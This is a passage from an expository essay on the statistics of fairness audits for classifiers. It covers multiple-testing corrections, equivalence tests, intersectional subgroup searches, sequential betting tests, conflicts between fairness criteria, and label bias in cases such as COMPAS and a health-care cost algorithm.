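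A developer could exploit this by adding comparisons that nobody was worried about, since a p-value of 0.01 is significant under Bonferroni in a set of five tests but not in a set of six. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe how people can make a model look fair by adding or removing attributes, or by reporting only a favourable measure. One of their datasets, a US survey of medical spending, has 134 yes-or-no attributes, and correcting for all of them would lower the cut-off to about 0.0004. They discuss Bonferroni as a countermeasure, and it does stop a critic from searching through attributes until one is significant. But they also note that a company may want a non-significant result, and the correction makes that result more likely.

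The correction's effect is clearer when it is applied to confidence intervals. To be 95% confident in 20 intervals at once, the auditor would have to widen the one for the 40-person subgroup. Instead of running from about 24 points worse than the overall score to 4 points better, it would run from about 32 points worse to 12 points better. The wider interval shows that the data have become less conclusive, which the words "not significant after correction" do not convey.

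The auditor should choose which error rate to control based on the claim being made. Controlling the family-wise error rate makes sense when any single accusation of bias would have serious consequences, and controlling the false discovery rate makes sense when the tests are a screen for further investigation. Neither limits the chance of missing a real gap, which is the error that matters when concluding that a model is unbiased.

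An omnibus test avoids the correction because it is a single test at the full 5% level. It works well when many groups have moderate gaps. Suppose there are 20 groups of 40 people each, and accuracy is 80% for half the groups and 90% for the rest. An omnibus test would detect the disparity about 65% of the time, while 20 Bonferroni-corrected tests would find at least one significant difference less than a third of the time. However, the omnibus test does not identify which groups are affected.

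### Showing that every gap is small

An auditor who wants to claim that all gaps are negligible can run an equivalence test for each group and make the claim only if every test passes. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because requiring more tests to pass cannot make a false claim more likely. Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle. It is also why the two one-sided tests within each equivalence test need no correction.

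Requiring a model to pass every test reduces power. If a fair model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing them all. To have an 80% chance of passing all ten, it needs about a 98% chance on each. With a five-point margin, that requires about 790 people per group (7,900 in total) instead of 440.

The exemption from correction covers only the claim about all the groups together. An auditor who runs 20 equivalence tests and certifies the groups that pass makes a separate claim about each one. If all 20 gaps were exactly as large as the margin, at least one group would wrongly pass up to 64% of the time.

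The optimist's and pessimist's scores proposed by Himmelreich and colleagues differ in the same way. The pessimist claims a minimum accuracy only if every group's lower bound reaches it, so the pessimist needs no correction. The optimist denies that the model reaches the minimum if any group's upper bound falls below it, so testing more groups produces more false alarms. Himmelreich and colleagues don't account for multiple testing in their main formulas, and they say the method needs to be extended to cover it. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups, the optimist would add 2.81 standard errors to the accuracy instead of 1.64, which would raise the optimist's score for the 40-person subgroup from 86% to 94%.

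### Combinations of attributes

Testing one attribute at a time can miss a disparity. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. If the classifier is 95% accurate for Black men and white women but 75% accurate for Black women and white men, its accuracy is 85% for each sex and for each race. Separate tests by sex and by race have no gap to detect, however large the sample.

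Testing combinations solves this, but each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups and halves their average size. The table shows the gap that each test would detect with 80% power, assuming the 2,000-case test set is divided evenly among the groups and overall accuracy is 85%.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Groups | People per group | Minimum detectable gap, uncorrected | With Bonferroni |
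|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |
| 3 | 8 | 250 | 7.4 points | 9.8 points |
| 5 | 32 | 62 or 63 | 16 points | 25 points |

Ten attributes would produce 1,024 groups with about two people in each. Even if accuracy were 85% for everyone, the classifier would get both cases wrong in about 23 of those groups. Scores for individual groups are almost useless at that size, so researchers have developed methods that search all the groups together or set joint limits on their gaps.

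### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, present Conditional Bias Scan, which looks for the subgroup with the strongest statistical evidence of bias. The auditor chooses a protected class, such as Black defendants, and a fairness measure, such as the false positive rate. The method then has three stages:

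1. Estimate the result that each member of the class would get if membership made no difference. The estimate comes from people outside the class, with more weight on those who resemble its members in other respects.
2. Search for the subgroup whose actual results differ most convincingly from these estimates. The algorithm improves the subgroup's definition one attribute at a time and restarts from many random points, because there are too many combinations to try them all.
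3. Repeat the search on shuffled data that contain no bias, and record the highest score each time. The original subgroup is significant only if its score beats nearly all of these.

The last stage corrects for the search, because it compares the best result in the real data with the best results that chance produces.

Boxer and colleagues applied the scan to the COMPAS risk scores. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS had classified 44% of Black defendants as high risk, compared with 19% of others. This gap was only slightly larger than the one earlier analyses had found for Black defendants in general (42% against 20%). The scan also found a less obvious difference by age. COMPAS's predictions fitted older and younger defendants about equally well overall, but among men with five or fewer prior offences, those aged 25 and over reoffended less often than younger men with similar risk scores.

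A null result means that no subgroup's score was clearly higher than the highest scores that chance produces. Those chance scores rise as the auditor adds attributes, so a real gap in a small group can easily go undetected. Boxer and colleagues warn that poor estimates in the first stage also make the scan more likely to miss bias. Their main simulations measured how closely the detected subgroup matched the one with planted bias, not how often the result was significant, so they don't show how strongly a null result counts against bias.

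### Testing the average of the worst gaps

Another approach is to stop trying to measure the single largest gap. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) prove in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* that, when groups are equally common, the number of cases needed to test the largest gap grows in proportion to the number of groups. With 50,000 cases and more than about 200,000 groups, no test for a ten-point gap can do much better than guessing. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes would produce more groups than that.

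One proposed test uses the average gap among the worst-treated share of groups. In finance, the average loss in the worst cases is called conditional value at risk. With 100 equally weighted groups and a share of 10%, the measure is the average of the ten largest gaps. For a fixed share and a fixed average gap, the number of cases needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of groups, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 requires about ten times as many cases, rather than 100 times as many.

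The test saves data because it does not need a precise score for any group. If accuracy varies between groups, two people from the same group will get matching results more often than two people from different groups. The auditor can use such pairs to estimate the variance in accuracy across groups, which is related to the measure by:

variance across groups ≥ share × (average gap in that share)²

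If the share is 10% and the average gap is ten points, the variance must be at least 0.001. The test reports a disparity if the estimated variance is at least half of that. An auditor who can choose whom to sample can take two people from each of a random selection of groups. The number of cases needed then doesn't depend on the total number of groups, as long as no group carries too much weight.

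The average of the worst gaps can't exceed the largest gap, so a positive result is also evidence that at least one group has a gap that large. A negative result is much less informative, because averaging can hide a large gap in a single group. If accuracy is 40 points below average for one of 100 groups and close to average for the rest, the ten largest gaps average only about four points, and a test for an average gap of ten points would probably be negative. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their method can overlook rare groups. Their simulations don't measure this risk, because the 45-point difference they simulated affects a fifth of the groups.

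### Separate rules for flagging and certifying

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) control different error rates for flagging and certifying groups. To flag groups with harmful gaps, they use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which tolerates some false flags. To certify groups, they reverse the null hypothesis, as an equivalence test does, and limit the probability of making even one false certification. They use the stricter limit for certification because they consider a false certification more harmful than a false flag.

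One certification method repeatedly resamples the whole test set and each time records the largest change in any group's estimate, after adjusting for group size. The resulting limits hold for all the groups at once. Each resample keeps people's combinations of attributes intact, so the method accounts for overlap between groups and loses less statistical power than a Bonferroni correction.

An audit of COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants looked for combinations of race, sex and age with false positive rates more than five points above average. With the false discovery rate set at 10%, the audit flagged younger Black defendants and nearly every group under 25.

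If a group is neither flagged nor certified, the results don't establish whether it suffers a harmful gap. Many groups will be in this position, very probably including the 40-person subgroup. In one simulation, the method certified about 15% of the groups that met the required standard when it had 100 cases in total, and 71% when it had 1,600. With a stricter standard, the figures were 4% and 57%. The guarantee against false certificates is only approximate in small samples. In another simulation with a 10% limit, at least one false certificate appeared in 14.5% to 17% of trials with 100 to 400 cases, and in 9.5% with 1,600.

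### Auditing again as data arrive

Auditors often test a deployed model repeatedly. If they run an ordinary 5% test on all the data so far and stop as soon as the result is significant, the false alarm rate rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced tests and 25% with 20. A developer can also use repeated audits to hide a gap, by publishing only an audit that missed it. If each audit has an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the chance that at least one of five independent audits misses it is 67%.

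One correction is to halve the significance level for each new batch of data, but the tenth batch would then face a cut-off of about 0.00005. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that auditors can check as often as they like. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model is unfair. In each round, the auditor compares one person outside the subgroup with one inside it:

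new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (result outside − result inside))

A result is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. Before seeing each pair, the gambler chooses λ, the size and direction of the bet, from between −½ and ½. If λ is 0.3, the gambler's wealth rises by 30% when the classifier is right only for the outsider, falls by 30% when it is right only for the subgroup member, and stays the same otherwise.

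If there is no gap, the gambler has no advantage, so average wealth stays at 1. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that wealth reaches 20 to 5%, however long the game continues. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and report bias as soon as wealth reaches 20.

With 85% accuracy outside the subgroup and 75% inside it, the best constant bet is about 0.31. With that bet, wealth would typically be only about 2 after 40 pairs and would reach 20 after about 190. The auditor doesn't know the best bet in practice, so Chugg and colleagues start with a bet of zero and adjust it using earlier results, which means wealth takes longer to reach 20.

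Researchers compared the betting test with repeated permutation tests on credit, census and insurance data. Uncorrected permutation tests sometimes detected unfairness faster, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. Corrected permutation tests were usually slower than the betting test. The betting test also kept its false alarm rate when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, although it then took longer to detect the unfairness.

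To compare several groups, the auditor can list them, play a separate game for each neighbouring pair, and multiply the threshold of 20 by the number of games. This can be slow when scores change gradually along the list. If scores fall by one point from each group to the next in a list of 11, the first and last groups differ by ten points, but the auditor has to detect a one-point gap in every game, which takes roughly 100 times as much data as detecting a ten-point gap.

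If the gap stays constant, the test will eventually detect it, but wealth below 20 on any particular day does not show that the gap is small. Chugg and colleagues also describe a version that ignores gaps below a tolerance. Like Tang and colleagues' test, it can show a violation but not compliance.

### Choosing the main comparisons in advance

Even a valid correction fails if the auditor hides some of the tests. If a critic tries 20 comparisons and publishes only the one with a p-value of 0.01, readers won't know that it would fail a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. A developer could likewise hide the significant results and publish only the non-significant ones. Meding and Hagendorff note that researchers in other fields limit selective reporting by registering a study with a neutral party before they run it and publishing the results whatever they are.

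Wang recommends that auditors choose in advance the few main comparisons they would act on and a rule for when to stop collecting data. They should apply a correction to the main comparisons and treat everything else as exploratory, seeking more evidence before basing any high-stakes claim on it. Limiting the number of main comparisons also preserves power. With three instead of 20, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.017, and detecting a ten-point gap with 80% power takes about 200 people from the subgroup instead of 280.

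A short list of main comparisons can leave out the people whom the model serves worst. A developer who chooses the list has a reason to omit groups on which the model did badly in earlier tests, so someone independent should approve it. The list should include any group for which there is a specific reason to expect a problem, such as dark-skinned patients when a device relies on light. The auditor should still publish the size, estimated gap and interval for every other group tested. A later audit can then make a suspicious exploratory result one of its main comparisons and test it on new data.

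## Whether equal scores would show that a model is unbiased

An auditor could avoid every problem described so far by testing enough people, fixing the groups and the margin in advance, and using equivalence tests to show that the classifier's accuracy for every group is within five points of its overall accuracy. That would establish that the accuracy gaps are small, but "the model is unbiased" is a much broader claim, and equal accuracy can be poor evidence for it. In some cases, equal accuracy shows that a model serves one group worse than it could.

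### When the best possible model has unequal scores

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) studied the best predictor possible with the available information, which gives each person's true probability of the outcome. They considered six ways groups can differ. In the first three rows of the table, features such as smoking help cause the outcome. In the last three, the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms.

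| Setting | What differs between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common the features are | One group smokes more, but smoking is equally harmful to both |
| Outcome shift | The risk that goes with given features | Both groups smoke equally, but one has worse medical care |
| Complex causal shift | Both of these | One group smokes more and has worse care |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | A disease is more common in one group but has the same symptoms |
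| Presentation shift | The features that go with the outcome | A disease is equally common but has different symptoms |
| Complex anticausal shift | Both of these | A disease is more common in one group and has different symptoms |

In none of these settings does the best predictor guarantee equal performance across groups.

One of their simulations, of covariate shift, shows why. A person's risk of having a condition depends only on a test result, x, and the relation is the same in both groups:

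risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/2))

The test results average −2 in group A and 0 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The best predictor flags anyone whose risk is above 50%, which means anyone with x above zero. Its expected results follow from these figures.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the condition | 28% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 4% | 60% |
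| False positive rate | 1% | 40% |

Accuracy is 12 to 13 points lower for group B because most of its members have test results close to zero, where the condition is hardest to predict. Sensitivity, however, is lower for group A, where the predictor misses nearly everyone who has the condition. A hospital could find more of those people by flagging patients at a lower risk threshold, but no model using only this test result could be more accurate for either group.

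Equal accuracy would therefore be a bad sign here. No model can exceed 60% accuracy for group B, so a model with equal accuracy must be at least 12 points less accurate for group A than the best predictor. A developer could produce such a model by reversing the best predictor's predictions for a random 28% of group A. With enough data, an equivalence test with a five-point margin would pass the altered model and fail the original.

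Pfohl and colleagues propose comparisons that adjust for such differences. The auditor reweights the whole test set so that its test results are distributed like the subgroup's, and then calculates:

T = subgroup's score − reweighted overall score

In the example, T is zero for both groups, so the difference in test results explains the whole accuracy gap. The auditor can also match on the true outcome or the model's risk score, depending on which of the six settings seems to apply. When Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on California census records, people's other characteristics explained more of the racial gaps in predicting income than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

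But a T of zero doesn't show that the model is good. A model that reversed every prediction in the example would be only 28% accurate for group A and 40% for group B, and T would still be zero, because the model would make the same mistakes for anyone with the same test result. Explaining a gap also doesn't justify it. If group B's test results reflect years of poor medical care, a hospital may still have a duty to address the consequences. Pfohl and colleagues leave such questions open and recommend using the adjusted comparisons alongside ordinary subgroup scores.

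### People missing from the data

These results assume that the test set represents the people the model will be used on. Selection bias arises when some kinds of people are less likely to be in the data. If inclusion depends only on the model's inputs or on group membership, the best predictor that uses both remains accurate in the full population. If inclusion depends on both the outcome and the group, the predictor can be wrong by different amounts for different groups.

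In another of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data include 80% of the people without the condition from each group. They include 50% of those with the condition from one group but only 25% from the other, as might happen if sick people in the second group often cannot get to a hospital. Among people whose true risk is 50%, the condition affects 38% of those included from the first group and 24% of those included from the second. A model trained on these data would learn the lower figures, and an auditor using a test set collected in the same way would find its predictions accurate for both groups. Yet the model underestimates everyone's risk, especially in the group with worse access to care. Collecting more data in the same way would not reveal the error, so the auditor needs outside evidence about who is missing.

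### Equal accuracy with opposite errors

Even with representative data, accuracy doesn't show which errors a model makes. Suppose the classifier screens two groups of 1,000 people for a disease that 400 people in each group have.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged | 370 | 280 |
| Sick people missed | 30 | 120 |
| Healthy people flagged | 120 | 30 |
| Healthy people cleared | 480 | 570 |
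| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| False negative rate | 7.5% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Sick people in group D are four times as likely to go undiagnosed as those in group C, and healthy people in group C are four times as likely to face unnecessary treatment. The disease is equally common in both groups, so base rates don't explain the difference. An audit that compared only accuracy would find no gap, however many people it included.

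Which errors matter depends on how the model is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests comparing false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and false positive rates for decisions to detain people, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. For a risk score that a doctor reads, it recommends calibration. The choice of metric can change the conclusion, as it did for the chest X-ray models, whose false positive rates differed significantly by race while their AUROCs did not.

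### Why fairness criteria conflict

Equality on every measure is usually impossible, so an auditor can rarely avoid the choice by requiring it. The best-known case is the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores, which began in 2016 when ProPublica reported that the scores had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants labelled high risk reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

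Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, because for any group:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. In the COMPAS data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so p / (1 − p) was 1.04 and 0.64. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, FPR must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. A developer could equalize FPR and keep PPV equal, but only by making the tool worse at identifying Black reoffenders than white ones. If it identified 65% of white reoffenders, it could identify only 40% of Black reoffenders.

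The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. If a useful but imperfect model has equal PPV across groups with different base rates, at least one of its error rates differs across those groups.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, explain that when base rates differ, no informative score can exactly satisfy any two of three common criteria unless it is perfect. The criteria are equal distributions of scores, equal error rates at every threshold, and scores that mean the same thing in each group. They also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair, because if the groups' data differ at all, some further criterion will show a difference. But that criterion could be any statistical comparison between the groups, including one that affects nobody's treatment, so an auditor still learns something useful by checking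 the errors that do the most harm.

### When the recorded answers are skewed

All these measures compare predictions with recorded answers. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that common fairness measures implicitly assume these records are right. Suppose 200 people in a group have a disease but doctors have diagnosed only 140 of them. A model that reproduces the medical records exactly would score 100% for every group, yet miss 30% of the sick people in this one.

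Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) describe a similar case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its predictions fitted both groups about equally well. Among the 5% of patients with the highest risk scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The researchers write that on this measure "one could call the algorithm unbiased."

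The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, though, and cost is a skewed measure of need. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. If the algorithm had ranked equally sick patients equally, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

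Obermeyer and colleagues could see this only because they had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as costs. The cost predictions might well have passed an equivalence test. Audits of COMPAS raise a similar concern because they count rearrests. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) treats rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the recorded base rates exaggerate the difference between the groups, and some predictions counted as correct are wrong.

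Labels can also change the result of a significance test without any change in the model. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) tested a model that outlines bones and discs in neck scans. They scored its outlines of 76 scans twice, once against expert-checked outlines and once against a similar model's outlines. Of 63 tests for differences by sex, race or age, none was significant with the expert labels, but 11 were with the machine labels, all for age. Yet the largest age gap was smaller with the machine labels, at 0.6 points instead of 2.7 on a 100-point scale of overlap. It became significant because the two models' outlines matched so closely that scores within each group varied only a quarter as much.

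Juni and colleagues describe the model as fair by every standard measure, which is more than their data can support. In the main audit of 228 scans, about two-thirds of the reference labels came from a machine. The expert-labelled set included only about 20 Black patients, and Juni and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what it can show about race. They are right, however, that anyone who makes a fairness claim should report where the labels came from and how large the gaps are.

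### Other groups, places and years

An audit also covers only the groups, place and period it tested. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed models that predict complications after surgery in hospitals for US military veterans. They trained the models on data from 2013 and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, using more than 1.5 million operations. The pneumonia model became less accurate for Black and white patients, but accuracy fell faster for Black patients and the gap grew. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups without closing the gap.

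These trends also depended on the measure. Between men and women, the pneumonia model's accuracy gap widened over the decade while its calibration gap narrowed, so two auditors using different measures could have reached opposite conclusions about whether unfairness was growing. The dataset was very large but still had too few patients to track racial groups other than Black and white. Because 91% of the operations were on men, the results may not apply to a hospital where most surgical patients are women.

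### What an auditor can claim

Measured performance is still useful. An auditor should investigate a large gap, because it may come from too little training data, poor labels or a threshold that suits one group badly. It may instead come from a difference in the groups' circumstances, which is also worth knowing. Small gaps are informative too when the measure captures the main harm and the labels are trustworthy. A patient has good reason to care whether a cancer test misses more tumours in people like them, even though equal miss rates would not prove the test fair in every respect.

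An equivalence result supports a narrow claim that names what the auditor tested. For a subgroup in which the classifier gets 374 of 440 cases right, the auditor could write:

> Among 440 patients over 70 at two city hospitals in 2026, the classifier's accuracy was within five percentage points of its overall accuracy of 85% (90% confidence interval for the gap: 2.8 points worse to 2.8 points better). We set the five-point margin before testing. Specialists supplied the correct diagnoses. We did not compare false negative rates or test patients at other hospitals.

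Readers can check whether each part of this statement covers their intended use. A clinic that treats mostly rural patients would know that it needs its own test. If the auditor wrote only "The classifier is unbiased," the clinic might not realize this, because readers might assume that the auditor checked every group and every kind of error. They also couldn't tell whether "unbiased" means that errors average out to zero or that the model treats groups alike.

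Regulators can require companies to support a broad claim that a model is unbiased. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claim that its facial recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias." The company settled, and the final order bars it from claiming a lack of bias unless it has competent and reliable testing to support the claim. A company could meet that standard much more easily if it claimed a specific difference in error rates between named groups instead of "zero bias".
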